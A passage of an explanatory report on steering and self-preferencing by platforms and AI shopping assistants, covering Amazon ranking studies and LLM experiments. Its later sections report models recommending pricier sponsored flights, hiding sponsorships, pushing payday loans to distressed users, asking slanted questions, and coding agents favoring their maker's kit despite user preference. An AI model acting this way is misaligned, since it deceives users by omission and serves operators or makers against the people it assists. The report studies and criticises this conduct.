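Charging users also reduces the temptation to steer them. According to *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013), platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them, because they lose the fee as well as any commissions when a consumer leaves. A $20 monthly subscription is worth $240 a year. If half of steered users found out and half of those left, the operator would lose $60 in subscription revenue per steered user, before subtracting what it saved by no longer serving those who left. That is more than the $52.50 it gains from steering.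 If only a tenth found out and half of those left, it would lose $12, so the operator of a paid assistant may still steer users when they can't check its advice.

Paid recommendations can also leave consumers better off than no recommendations. In Janssen and Williams's *Influencing Search*, firms pay a social media influencer whose tastes resemble those of her followers. The followers look at her recommendation first but keep searching if they don't like it, which gives her a reason to be honest. An assistant's user can likewise inspect a recommended shirt and keep searching if they don't like it, but to judge a recommended flight they would need to see the other fares.

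### Are reputation and competition enough?

The most common argument against worrying about steering is that an operator that abuses its users' trust will lose them to a rival. Inderst and Ottaviani's model includes a version of this argument. An adviser who makes one unsuitable sale loses all future business, so the adviser's concern for suitability, w, equals the present value of the commissions they expect to earn later. High commissions therefore make bad advice more tempting today but also give the adviser more future income to lose.

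This works well for repeat purchases of products whose quality is easy to see. A household that buys printer ink every month will soon notice if the assistant picks cartridges that leak, and may notice if the price has gone up since the last order. A general assistant also has more at stake than a travel agent, because a user who leaves over a bad flight stops asking it about groceries and insurance too. A large operator such as Google or Amazon also can't easily escape a bad reputation, though the owner of a small shopping bot might. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines AI agents whose owners can abandon a damaged identity and start again under a new one, which makes reputation a weaker check on their behavior.

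Reputation works less well for rare purchases, because users have little to compare the result with. Someone who takes out one mortgage in ten years may never learn that another lender would have charged less. Inderst and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees whether the customer got a suitable product. But a user who took flight B arrived safely, paid less than the trip was worth to them and never heard of flight A. They may recommend the assistant to friends. In Zac and Gal's shopping experiment, participants neither detected the chatbot's manipulation nor penalized it.

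Even well-informed users can receive bad recommendations. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows this in a model where customers know exactly how often a firm recommends its product to people it doesn't suit. Suppose the product costs $75 to supply. It has a 50% chance of suiting a picky customer, who values it at $110 if it does and $30 if it doesn't. Flexible customers always value it at $90, and the firm charges everyone $90.

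If the firm recommended the product only to the picky customers it suited, each of them would gain $20. But the firm can also recommend it to a third of the picky customers it doesn't suit. Three-quarters of the picky customers who get a recommendation then like the product, so it is worth $90 to them on average, which is the price they pay. Following the advice is still rational, but a quarter of these buyers lose $60. If picky customers are a small enough share of the market, this policy is the firm's most profitable one. Reputation doesn't prevent the policy, because the advice is exactly as good as customers expect.

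Competition between operators helps limit steering if users choose freely among them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that people are likely to prefer assistants that don't show them ads, so a rival without ads could attract dissatisfied users. But Hagiu and Jullien explain why competition may not end diversion. If every store is available through every intermediary and each consumer uses only one intermediary, similar intermediaries compete for consumers by giving the best recommendations. If each store signs up with only one intermediary and consumers use several, intermediaries compete for the stores instead, which can lead to more diversion than under a monopoly.

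Assistants often look like the favorable case, since many sellers are available through several of them and a person may use just one. But the prediction fails if that person uses the assistant that came with the phone and never considers another. How often people switch is an empirical question, but a default that people rarely change lowers s, which in turn lowers λ. It also makes operators compete for phone makers first, because a company has to win over the phone maker to become the preset assistant.

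## Do platforms favor their own products in rankings and recommendations?

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon's website. Several studies have found that Amazon's brands rank higher in its search results than similar products. It is harder to show that they rank higher than they deserve to, and the best estimates suggest that the higher ranking does shoppers little harm in the short run. But those estimates come from pages that list many products, while an assistant may name only one.

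### Why a high rank doesn't prove favoritism

*The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt) shows the results of a July 2025 Amazon search for "usb c stick". Amazon sold the first product, which was the most expensive of the first three. This looks like self-preferencing, but a neutral ranking could also have put the product first if it arrived sooner or had better reviews.

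The usual test tries to separate these explanations with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant:

rank = α × own + β × features + error.

Here "own" is 1 for the platform's products and 0 for everyone else's, and the features usually include price, ratings and delivery. Rank 1 is the top of the page, so an α of −4 means the platform's products appear four positions higher than others with the same recorded features.

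This estimate can be too high or too low. If Amazon's USB stick ranks high because shoppers rarely return it, and the researchers have no data on returns, a fair ranking will look biased. But some of the recorded features may result from earlier favoritism. A product that spends a year at the top of the page sells more and collects more reviews. If the researchers count those reviews as merit, they will underestimate how much the platform has favored it.

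### A causal definition

The simplest rule against self-preferencing would forbid the ranking software from using product ownership as an input. Haupt explains that this doesn't work well because shoppers may prefer the platform's product for reasons that the recorded features miss. The platform could also use a proxy, such as whether an item ships from its own warehouse, and get much the same ranking.

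Haupt's alternative comes from algorithmic fairness, a field that studies whether automated decisions, such as those in school admissions, treat groups of people unfairly. Under this definition, ownership may affect a product's rank only by changing how shoppers are likely to respond to the product. Let A be ownership, X the product's other features, C the competing products, R the rank, and Y whether the shopper clicks or buys. For each possible rank r, the platform makes a prediction Y′ᵣ, which must be right on average:

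E[Y′ᵣ | X, A, C] = E[Y | X, A, C, do(R = r)].

The term do(R = r) means that the platform sets the product's rank to r, whatever rank it would normally get. This matters because products that usually rank first sell well partly because they are good, so ordinary sales records overstate the effect of rank on sales.

The ranking is free of self-preferencing if

A ⊥ R | Y′, C.

In words, once we know the predictions and the competing products, ownership tells us nothing more about the rank. Suppose shoppers would buy either of two USB sticks 8% of the time in the top position, and equally often in any lower one. The platform may not put its own stick first more often than the rival's. If its own stick would sell 10% of the time, it may. (Haupt adds a technical condition: once we know the ownership, the ranking and the competitors, the prediction must carry no further information about the purchase.)

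Haupt also describes how a platform could show that it complies. It would measure how closely each feature tracks ownership, and let those that track it closely affect rank only through the prediction. It would randomly shuffle rankings for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%, to learn how position affects purchases. An auditor could then check whether the platform's declared rule reproduces its actual rankings. A platform that earns far more on its own goods than on other sellers' would probably fail to comply if it ranked products by profit, because profit would reveal ownership.

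This definition measures merit by what people click or buy, which may not be what serves them best. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) instead call a ranking biased if its results fall below the best attainable combination of benefits to consumers and sellers. Their standard is closer to what users care about, but testing it requires sales data that platforms rarely share.

### Amazon's search results

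For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon customers in 2022. Amazon's brands appeared about 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search. After the researchers accounted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search, the advantage fell to 3.8 positions. Paying for a sponsored listing was worth about 6.6 positions.

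Searches returned 76 results on average, but an advantage of 3.8 positions can still affect which products shoppers see. They saw only about half of the products on a full page, and in 72% of searches they never went past the first page. Farronato and colleagues had no data on clicks or purchases for each product, so they couldn't rule out that Amazon's brands ranked higher because they were more popular.

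*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024), a much larger study, found a much larger gap. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches, such as "AA batteries", every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from mid-2023 to March 2024. Across 8.2 million listings, Amazon's brands ranked 24 positions higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and Prime eligibility. This figure isn't directly comparable with 3.8, because Waldfogel's searches returned about 150 products and the regression controlled for fewer features.

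Waldfogel's most informative result is that the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell suddenly in October 2023, from about 30 positions to about 20, while other major brands stayed roughly where they were. The month before, the European Union had designated Amazon a gatekeeper under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which prohibits large platforms from ranking their own products more favorably than similar ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also sued Amazon that month, partly over its search results.

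Amazon's products probably didn't become less appealing in a single month, so Waldfogel interprets the drop as a change in how Amazon treated them. In March 2024, Amazon told European regulators that its rankings were unbiased. If that was true, the earlier rankings must have favored its brands. Alternatively, the earlier positions may have been deserved, and the change may have made shoppers worse off. It is also unclear which authority Amazon was responding to, since the drop was similar in the EU, the United States and elsewhere.

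A revised version of the study, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), found that only about a quarter of the change came from giving the same products lower positions. The rest came from changes in which products Amazon listed at all. The share of its available own-brand products that appeared in the first three pages fell from nearly 55% to about 45%. Waldfogel counted only products that Amazon still sold, so discontinued brands don't explain the drop.

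*Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), a review for Norway's competition authority, describes a study by Jürgensmeier and Skiera that found little sign of systematic self-preferencing on Amazon's sites in three countries. Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured a product's visibility across the whole platform because they argued that its position in particular searches can be misleading. This result and the finding of an advantage could both be right if Amazon's brands do unusually well in common searches but not across the site as a whole.

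### Who wins the "Buy Now" button

A closer parallel to an assistant's single answer is the Buy Box, the part of an Amazon product page that contains the "Buy Now" button. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon usually chooses one to receive the orders placed through that button. Shoppers can click through to other offers, but about 80% of sales go through the Buy Box, according to an industry estimate in Raval (2022), *Steering in One Click*. Favoritism is also easier to measure here, because the sellers offer an identical product and differ only in price and service.

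Raval collected 3.5 million offers for about 830,000 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, built a model that predicts which offer Amazon will choose, and used it to compare Amazon's own offer with that of a hypothetical rival with a million customer ratings, all positive. If the rival pays Amazon to store and ship its goods, Amazon's algorithm treats its price as if it were 16% higher, so the rival would have to charge about $17 to match a $20 offer from Amazon. If the rival ships its own goods, the algorithm treats its price as if it were 46% higher, though part of this difference may reflect slower delivery, which the model doesn't measure separately.

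Amazon's preference for its shipping service has a bigger effect than its preference for itself as a seller. When Raval simulated a Buy Box that treated Amazon the same as a perfect rival that uses Amazon's warehouses, Amazon's share of wins fell by only half a percentage point and the average price rose by 0.1%. When the simulation also gave equal treatment to perfect rivals that ship their own goods, Amazon's share fell by 7.2 points and the average price fell by 0.6%. An operator can therefore favor itself without selling the product, if it earns money from another part of the sale. An assistant could do this by preferring merchants who use its operator's payment service.

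In *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, Lee and Musolff (2023) use sales records, which most researchers lack, from a company that sets prices for Amazon merchants. They estimate that Amazon's advantage in the Buy Box is equivalent to a 6% discount, and that 34% of shoppers consider only the recommended offer.

Even so, they conclude that the advantage benefits consumers slightly, by about $9 per product per month, because shoppers tend to prefer buying from Amazon. The advantage also had little effect on how many merchants chose to compete. But if Amazon used it to raise prices by more than 2%, or 40 cents on a $20 item, consumers could be worse off.

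Lee and Musolff note that the usual definition of self-preferencing requires harm to consumers, so by that definition Amazon isn't self-preferencing. A definition based on the reasons for the ranking does not require harm. Studies disagree about whether consumers are harmed. Raval cites Chen and Tsai, who found that Amazon recommended products it sold itself over those of other merchants in a way that was inconsistent with serving consumers.

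Amazon's Buy Box provides evidence that a single recommendation can make sellers cut their prices. Amazon's algorithm puts so much weight on price that sellers compete hard to win the Buy Box. Lee and Musolff estimate that the recommendations lower the cheapest offer by an average of 28% of the manufacturer's suggested price. This supports the theoretical prediction that competition for first place benefits buyers when the platform awards it mainly for low prices.

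Platforms with no product of their own to promote can also use rankings to protect their business. Garcia Pires and colleagues describe research that found hotels ranked lower on an online travel agency's site if they charged less on a rival site. An assistant that ranked hotels this way would discourage them from offering lower prices elsewhere, and its users could not see why a hotel was missing.

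### Are shoppers worse off?

*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports an experiment that hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers to find out how much shoppers value them. In the experiment, 1,579 people chose products in categories such as socks, batteries and paper towels. A browser extension removed Amazon's brands from the pages one group saw, removed random products for a second group, and changed nothing for a third. To encourage realistic choices, the researchers bought about a third of the participants one of the products they had chosen.

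Without Amazon's brands, people chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They didn't search for longer or visit other shops more often. The researchers then used these choices to model what shoppers value and simulated several changes. In the table, consumer surplus is the value of a purchase to the shopper minus its price and the effort of finding it. Consumer surplus averaged $3.23 per search before any change.

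| Simulated change | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove all Amazon brands | −5.4% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon brands down six positions | −0.30% |
| Move Amazon brands down five positions | −0.26% |

The first row shows that shoppers value having Amazon's brands available, but it doesn't show whether Amazon ranks them fairly. The last two rows are more direct evidence on self-preferencing. Amazon's brands appeared about six positions higher than products with similar visible features, and about five positions higher after the researchers also adjusted for appeal that those features didn't capture. Yet removing this advantage made shoppers worse off by about one cent per search.

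This is because people's tastes differ. In a survey, participants valued an Amazon-branded product $1.75 less, on average, than a comparable $25 product from another company. But a sizable group would pay more for the Amazon brand, and these people benefit when it is easy to find. Removing Amazon's brands hurt battery shoppers most and barely affected moisturizer shoppers. An assistant that suggests Amazon Basics batteries first may therefore be giving many of its users good advice.

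These estimates cover only the short run, because other sellers in the simulations could change their prices but couldn't improve their products or enter or leave the market. The researchers also had to assume how sensitive shoppers are to price, using outside data on sellers' profit margins. All the participants were regular Amazon customers who shopped on a computer. One of the three researchers, Fradkin, joined Amazon as an employee in August 2025, after they had completed the work.

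Over time, rankings could affect which products exist. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues, which found that after Britain's competition authority restricted Amazon's control over the Buy Box, lower-ranked merchants left the markets for top-rated products and moved into less popular niches. This suggests that merchants respond to how a platform ranks them, but it doesn't show whether shoppers benefited.

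Economic theory doesn't settle whether platforms harm consumers by favoring their own products. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, argues that the conditions for harm are rarely met, because a platform usually promotes its own product when that product costs less to supply or sells better. Garcia Pires and colleagues point to models by Massimo Motta in which self-preferencing keeps consumers from better or cheaper products, even when sellers have other ways to reach those consumers.

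Farronato and colleagues note that supermarkets also promote their own brands, which account for almost 20% of products sold in physical shops. Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of past Amazon purchases by participants in their study. Regulators treat Amazon differently because of its dominant position, and a popular default assistant could raise the same concern.

### What changes when there is only one slot

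A small bias can have a large effect when only one seller can win. Lee and Musolff estimate that a 1% higher price makes an offer roughly 20% less likely to win the Buy Box. If a seller's odds of winning fall with the twentieth power of its price, an advantage worth a 6% discount would let Amazon win about 78% of the time against a rival with an identical offer.

On a website, the rival can still reach people who compare offers. If 34% of shoppers take whatever the platform recommends and the rest split evenly between the two sellers, the rival gets 41% of sales. If everyone instead accepts the one seller an assistant names, the rival gets 22%. The rival's sales fall by almost half in this example, although buyers are no worse off because the offers are identical.

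Users lose more when their tastes differ. Suppose 30 out of 100 shoppers would get $2 more value from Amazon's batteries, and the other 70 would get $1 more from a rival's. On a web page that lists Amazon's first, the 70 can scroll down. If the effort of scrolling is worth 10 cents to each of them, they lose $7 in total. If an assistant mentions only Amazon's batteries and everyone accepts, those 70 lose $70. If it names only the rival's, the other 30 would lose $60. An assistant that knew each person's preference could avoid both losses.

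This is why the one-cent estimate can't simply be applied to assistants. Shoppers can still find a product that drops six positions on a page, but if an assistant names only one product, dropping from first to second removes it from the answer. The simulation that removed products is a closer match, and it produced much larger losses, though it is still an imperfect guide because its shoppers had dozens of alternatives.

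Self-preferencing is also harder to measure in an assistant, because the usual regression requires a ranked list and a single answer shows only the product the assistant chose. Researchers could ask the same question many times and count how often the assistant recommends its operator's product, but they would still need to know which other products it could have named. Haupt points out that an AI agent can favor its operator earlier, when it decides which merchants to consider and which pages to open. Outsiders who see only the final recommendation would miss this.

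Haupt's definition still applies to an assistant if A records whether an option is affiliated with the assistant's operator and R is the recommendation. Testing an assistant against it would require the operator's internal records and some random recommendations. Those recommendations could harm users more than a shuffled web page does, because a user who hears one suggestion can't look further down the list. Purchases are also a less reliable measure of quality when people tend to accept the first option they hear, as half the participants in the Alexa battery experiment did. An assistant could pass Haupt's test by always naming the product people are most likely to accept, even if an unfamiliar one would suit them better.

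None of these studies of Amazon's rankings and Buy Box measured what Alexa, Rufus or any other assistant recommends. Bain's earlier test of Alexa did, but it couldn't separate favoritism from merit. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to randomize whether an assistant offers its operator's product or a rival's, then let users compare what they bought with the alternatives they never heard about.

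## Do AI assistants put the operator ahead of the user?

Many language models recommend a worse option when the operator's instructions favor it, although some do so much less often than others. There is far less evidence that assistants steer users without such instructions. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers write a system prompt that names sponsors, as an operator would, then count how often the model recommends a sponsor at the user's expense.

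### A travel assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as travel assistants on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two economy flights. A sponsoring airline's flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other cost between $500 and $699. The researchers drew the airlines at random, so the sponsor's flight was no better on average.

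The system prompt included instructions to help customers but also to favor the sponsors. One version included the line "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". Two other wordings produced similar results.

Over 100 trials in each condition, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. In June, Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reported 15 such models, still a majority, perhaps because it used a later draft.

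The flight choice is one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues tested. They based these on advertising rules and on norms that linguists have identified in cooperative conversation, such as telling the truth and saying no more or less than the listener needs.

| Conflict | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The sponsor's flight costs more | 18 of 23 models recommended it more than half the time |
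| The user has already chosen another flight | Models brought up the sponsor's flight in about 30% to 100% of answers |
| The assistant describes both flights | Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsor's flight more about 95% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never |
| The sponsor's price looks bad | Models that mentioned the flight left out its price 21% of the time on average |
| The user doesn't know who the sponsors are | Models that mentioned the flight hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average |
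| The assistant can do the task itself | Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a paid service in 47% of answers, GPT-5.1 in none |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | All but one of the models tested recommended it more than 60% of the time |

### Wealthier customers and longer reasoning

Wu and colleagues also described each customer to the models. Some customers were neurosurgeons, lawyers or executives, while others were single parents or worked in fast food or a warehouse. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended the sponsor to the less wealthy customers more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to them, so its 37% average came entirely from the wealthy customers.

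When the models reasoned before answering, they treated wealthy customers and other customers even more differently. Reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to wealthy customers by 17.5 percentage points on average. It lowered the rate for other customers by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so the true effect could be zero.

A model that reasons may conclude that a neurosurgeon can afford the higher price, but the neurosurgeon still pays about $750 more for a seat that is, on average, no better. The comparison also mixes wealth with the reason for the trip. The wealthy customers wanted to see friends, attend a concert or take a vacation, while the others had urgent problems, such as a relative who needed care. Some of the difference could therefore be a response to the urgency of the trip.

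To find out whether the models were weighing the operator's income against the customer's money, the researchers added the customer's wealth to the prompt, along with a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ).

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α reflects how readily the model recommends sponsors in general, β how strongly it responds to the customer's extra cost, and γ how strongly it responds to the operator's commission. An extra $750 is three-quarters of a $1,000 bank balance but less than 1% of a $100,000 one, so a model with a high β mostly protects poorer customers.

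Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. On a comparable scale, Gemini 3 Pro's response to wealth (β) was 2.57 and its response to commission (γ) was 0.01. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the figures were 0.81 and 0.35. Some other models already recommended the sponsor almost every time, so a higher commission could hardly change their answers.

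This suggests that the models mostly reacted to the instruction and did not calculate what the operator would earn. An operator that cares about repeat business would steer users only if the commission were large enough to justify the risk. A model with a general instruction to favor sponsors may steer them for very little, such as a 1% commission of $13.50 on a $1,350 ticket.

The models recommended the expensive flight less often when the customer couldn't afford it, but not consistently. If the customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average. If the customer couldn't afford either, the average was 31%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive flight to 93% of the less wealthy customers.

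### Unwanted suggestions, hidden sponsors and payday loans

In the next experiment, the customer had already picked the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsor's flight in about 94% of its answers, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper's text gives a rate of 28% to 50%, depending on the customer's wealth, but its results table gives 56% to 90%.

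A suggestion like this can be useful if the alternative is better. Here the sponsor's flight was much more expensive, yet several models described it more favorably than the flight the customer had asked for. Because the researchers shuffled the airlines, an honest assistant would have described the sponsor's flight more favorably at most half the time. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in 18% of its suggestions to less wealthy customers and 43% of those to wealthy ones.

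Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any of the answers. The models misled customers mainly by leaving out information. The newer ones nearly always gave the price but often did not disclose that the airline was a sponsor. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsor's flight more than other flights, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of the answers that mentioned the sponsor's flight. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsor's flight nearly every time but failed to disclose the sponsorship in under 40% of such answers. A test that checked only for disclosure would therefore wrongly rank Grok above Claude.

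In the last two experiments, the operator gave the model a milder instruction, to promote certain companies only when the model believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. One group of users asked for help with a math problem, and the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Every model tried to solve the problem, so none withheld help to send users to a sponsor. But Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a study service in 25% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 39%.

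The other group had money problems, and the sponsors were two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer very expensive short-term loans. Some users were a few hundred dollars short on rent or couldn't pay for a brother's insulin. One had just gambled away their life savings. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time. Every other model in this test recommended them more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini always did when it answered with little or no reasoning.

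### Were the models just following instructions?

The travel blog post View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the study is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer their users, since the models favored sponsors after the researchers told them to. It also argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, because some travelers would pay more to fly Emirates than British Airways.

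The objection about instructions holds for the flight experiment. Every system prompt named sponsors, so the results show how well a model resists an operator that wants to steer users, not how often real operators give such instructions. Companies also need models that obey the system prompt so that their assistants follow company rules on refunds and baggage. The objection about quality is weaker because the airlines were chosen at random, so sponsors had no advantage on average.

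But obedience to the operator doesn't explain all the results. The instruction in the payday loan test allowed assistants to promote loans only for the user's benefit. An expensive loan might be better than going without insulin, but it is hard to see how it helps someone who has just gambled away their savings.

Some models also failed to follow an instruction to protect the customer. Wu and colleagues added an instruction to the flight prompt to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsor less often, but many still did so sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often than before in nearly every condition, and often more than 90% of the time. The prompt still included the original request to favor sponsors, so the instructions conflicted, but the added one came last and was hard to misread. Users may have more success when they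 make the request themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that one short user prompt defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

The role an operator gives an assistant may matter as much as an explicit request to favor sponsors. According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied which party a shopping agent acted for in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) and concluded that the assigned role biases the agent toward sponsors. If so, an operator could steer users with a prompt that merely describes the assistant as the shop's representative.

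The flight study also shows that the company that built the model isn't the only one responsible. The operator in that example is the booking website, which writes its own system prompt and could use the same model as a more honest competitor. Wu and colleagues argue that each website should have to show that its chatbot puts users first.

### Do newer models resist better?

All the models in the flight study date from 2025 or earlier, but the results give little reason to assume that progress alone will solve the problem. Larger or newer models treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

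Li tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Sol, with a subtler form of steering. The assistant only asked the user one question, and a separate model, which didn't know who the sponsor was, recommended a product based on the answer.

In one of Li's examples, a sponsor's headphones are much more comfortable than a rival's, the rival's are much better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. A fair question would ask the user to choose between the two features on which the headphones differ. Suppose the assistant instead asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares mostly about the rival's strength may truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks the sponsor's pair, so the user gets the wrong headphones even though nobody has lied.

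Li compared three instructions across 40 cases, with simulated users whose preferences were known in advance.

| Instruction to the assistant | Sponsor's product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask a useful question | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but remain helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The mild instruction changed none of the choices, and GPT-6 Sol still asked about both important features in 39 of the 40 cases. The manipulative instruction left users worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. An AI judge checked 20 of the resulting recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the user had said.

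GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, ignored a mild commercial hint, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would have done better in the flight test. Li's hint was gentler than a request to guide customers toward sponsors, and the model could influence the result only through its question. The 40 cases were also variations on a single template with two products and three features. The model did carry out the manipulative instruction, which is less encouraging.

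Two other tests from late 2026 suggest weaknesses that appear even without an instruction to ask slanted questions. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on an experiment with 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In the mock shop described earlier, by contrast, a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. A label that discourages a model in one setting may therefore fail to protect the user in another.

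In the other test, which concerned wealth, researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional user profiles with financial and job details, and ran 325,000 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to low-income ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). The model may be guessing that wealthy people want more comfortable flights, so the gap isn't necessarily steering. But an operator that earns a percentage of each sale would profit from that guess at the expense of a wealthy user who wanted the cheapest flight.

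### Ads that arrive through a tool

An assistant can also pass on a paid recommendation without being told to by its operator. Agents often use outside tools, such as a product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's owner can insert ads into the results, and what the user hears then depends on the model.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common ads are in the tools that AI assistants use. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 public MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). Of these, 226 returned ads in response to test queries. Only 52 of the 122,656 software packages that people can install to run such tools themselves contained ads. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login.

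The few ads are poorly labeled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid where they led. The ads changed substantially when a query signaled an intention to buy, but each tool's labeling stayed the same.

Most of these ads are less blatant than the sponsored flights. Typically the tool's owner adds a code to an ordinary product link and earns a commission if someone buys. The product might have appeared anyway, and the user may lose nothing. But the owner has a reason to favor products that pay a commission, and if the link is unlabeled, the model may not be able to warn the user.

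These ads don't count as steering by the assistant's operator unless the operator also owns the tool or shares the income. But because of them, an operator can't guarantee impartial advice just by keeping sponsors out of its own system prompt. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every ad in a tool's results carry a standard marker, which the app could show to the user whatever the model writes. A rule that covered only advertising networks would miss many of the ads, because the owners of about half of the 226 servers insert the ads themselves.

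### Do models favor their own maker?

In the tests so far, somebody paid for the recommendation or the researchers pretended they had. A model might also favor its maker's products without any instruction. The best example comes from coding agents, which write software and often have to choose which company's AI model it will use. The developer then pays that company each time the software calls the model, so the choice can produce income for years.

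*The Quiet Bundling* reports tests in which Claude, when free to choose, used the software kit of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used OpenAI's kit essentially every time. After each agent was told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched, while Claude kept choosing Anthropic's at about the same rate.

The agents also tended to favor their own models when they designed systems in which one AI model evaluates the work of others. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each tended to make their own model the judge, the role with the most authority. A developer who accepted this design would pay the model's maker for the judging and let that maker's model decide which other models perform well.

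None of this proves that Anthropic or OpenAI trained its agent to promote its own products. A model may write more reliable code with its maker's kit because it has seen more examples of it, and that would be a legitimate reason to choose the kit. Many people who use Claude to write code also have an Anthropic account already. But these explanations fit less well when the user has said that the rival's product is better. An agent that still chooses its maker's product is at least failing to act on what the user told it.

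The effect on competition could be similar whatever the cause. A developer who asks for a working program may never consider which AI model it should call, just as a voice shopper may never hear about a second brand of batteries. If most developers accept the agent's choice, each coding agent brings customers to its maker's other products without any payment for placement.

### What assistants do without a sales instruction

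When nobody tells an assistant to favor a seller, it often seems to act for the buyer. In Li's experiment, when asked a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsor's product in 40% of cases, which is also how often that product was the best option. The simulated users lost almost nothing compared with the best possible choice. But these were easy decisions between two products, and the recommender had accurate information about both.

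*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines how general assistants respond to people who want to buy something. In 279 older conversations with GPT models, 22.6% of the first replies contained a phrase that recommended something, and 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends". None used phrases that push the user toward a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In GPT-5.4's answers to 383 shopping prompts in 2026, these transaction phrases never appeared when the prompt asked for a recommendation, but they appeared in 9.5% of answers when the prompt mentioned buying or booking.

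This shows that the assistants don't talk like salespeople, but not that they give impartial advice. An assistant could steer a user toward a $950 flight in a calm comparison full of qualifications. Tannenbaum counted phrases and did not check whether the recommended products were the best ones for users. Tannenbaum also works for Aiso, a company that tracks how its customers' brands appear in AI answers. He cites a company-affiliated study that found better sales with Javo, a specialized AI sales agent. Businesses that sell such services benefit if merchants believe that ChatGPT won't sell their products for them.

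A small experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence because it changed only the assistant's role. GPT-5 Nano answered five shopping questions as a general assistant and again as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a next step toward a purchase in all five cases as a sales representative and in two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly chose the right product in three of the five cases. Five cases are too few to show whether a sales role makes recommendations worse, but they suggest that how often a general assistant encourages a purchase depends partly on its instructions.

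Operators can also display ads separately from the advice. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows them below the text the model writes. In the flight experiment, by contrast, the recommendation was itself the ad. A user can ignore an ad below the answer, but can't see whether the system prompt also told the model which products to recommend.

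## Do users notice steering, and do labels help?

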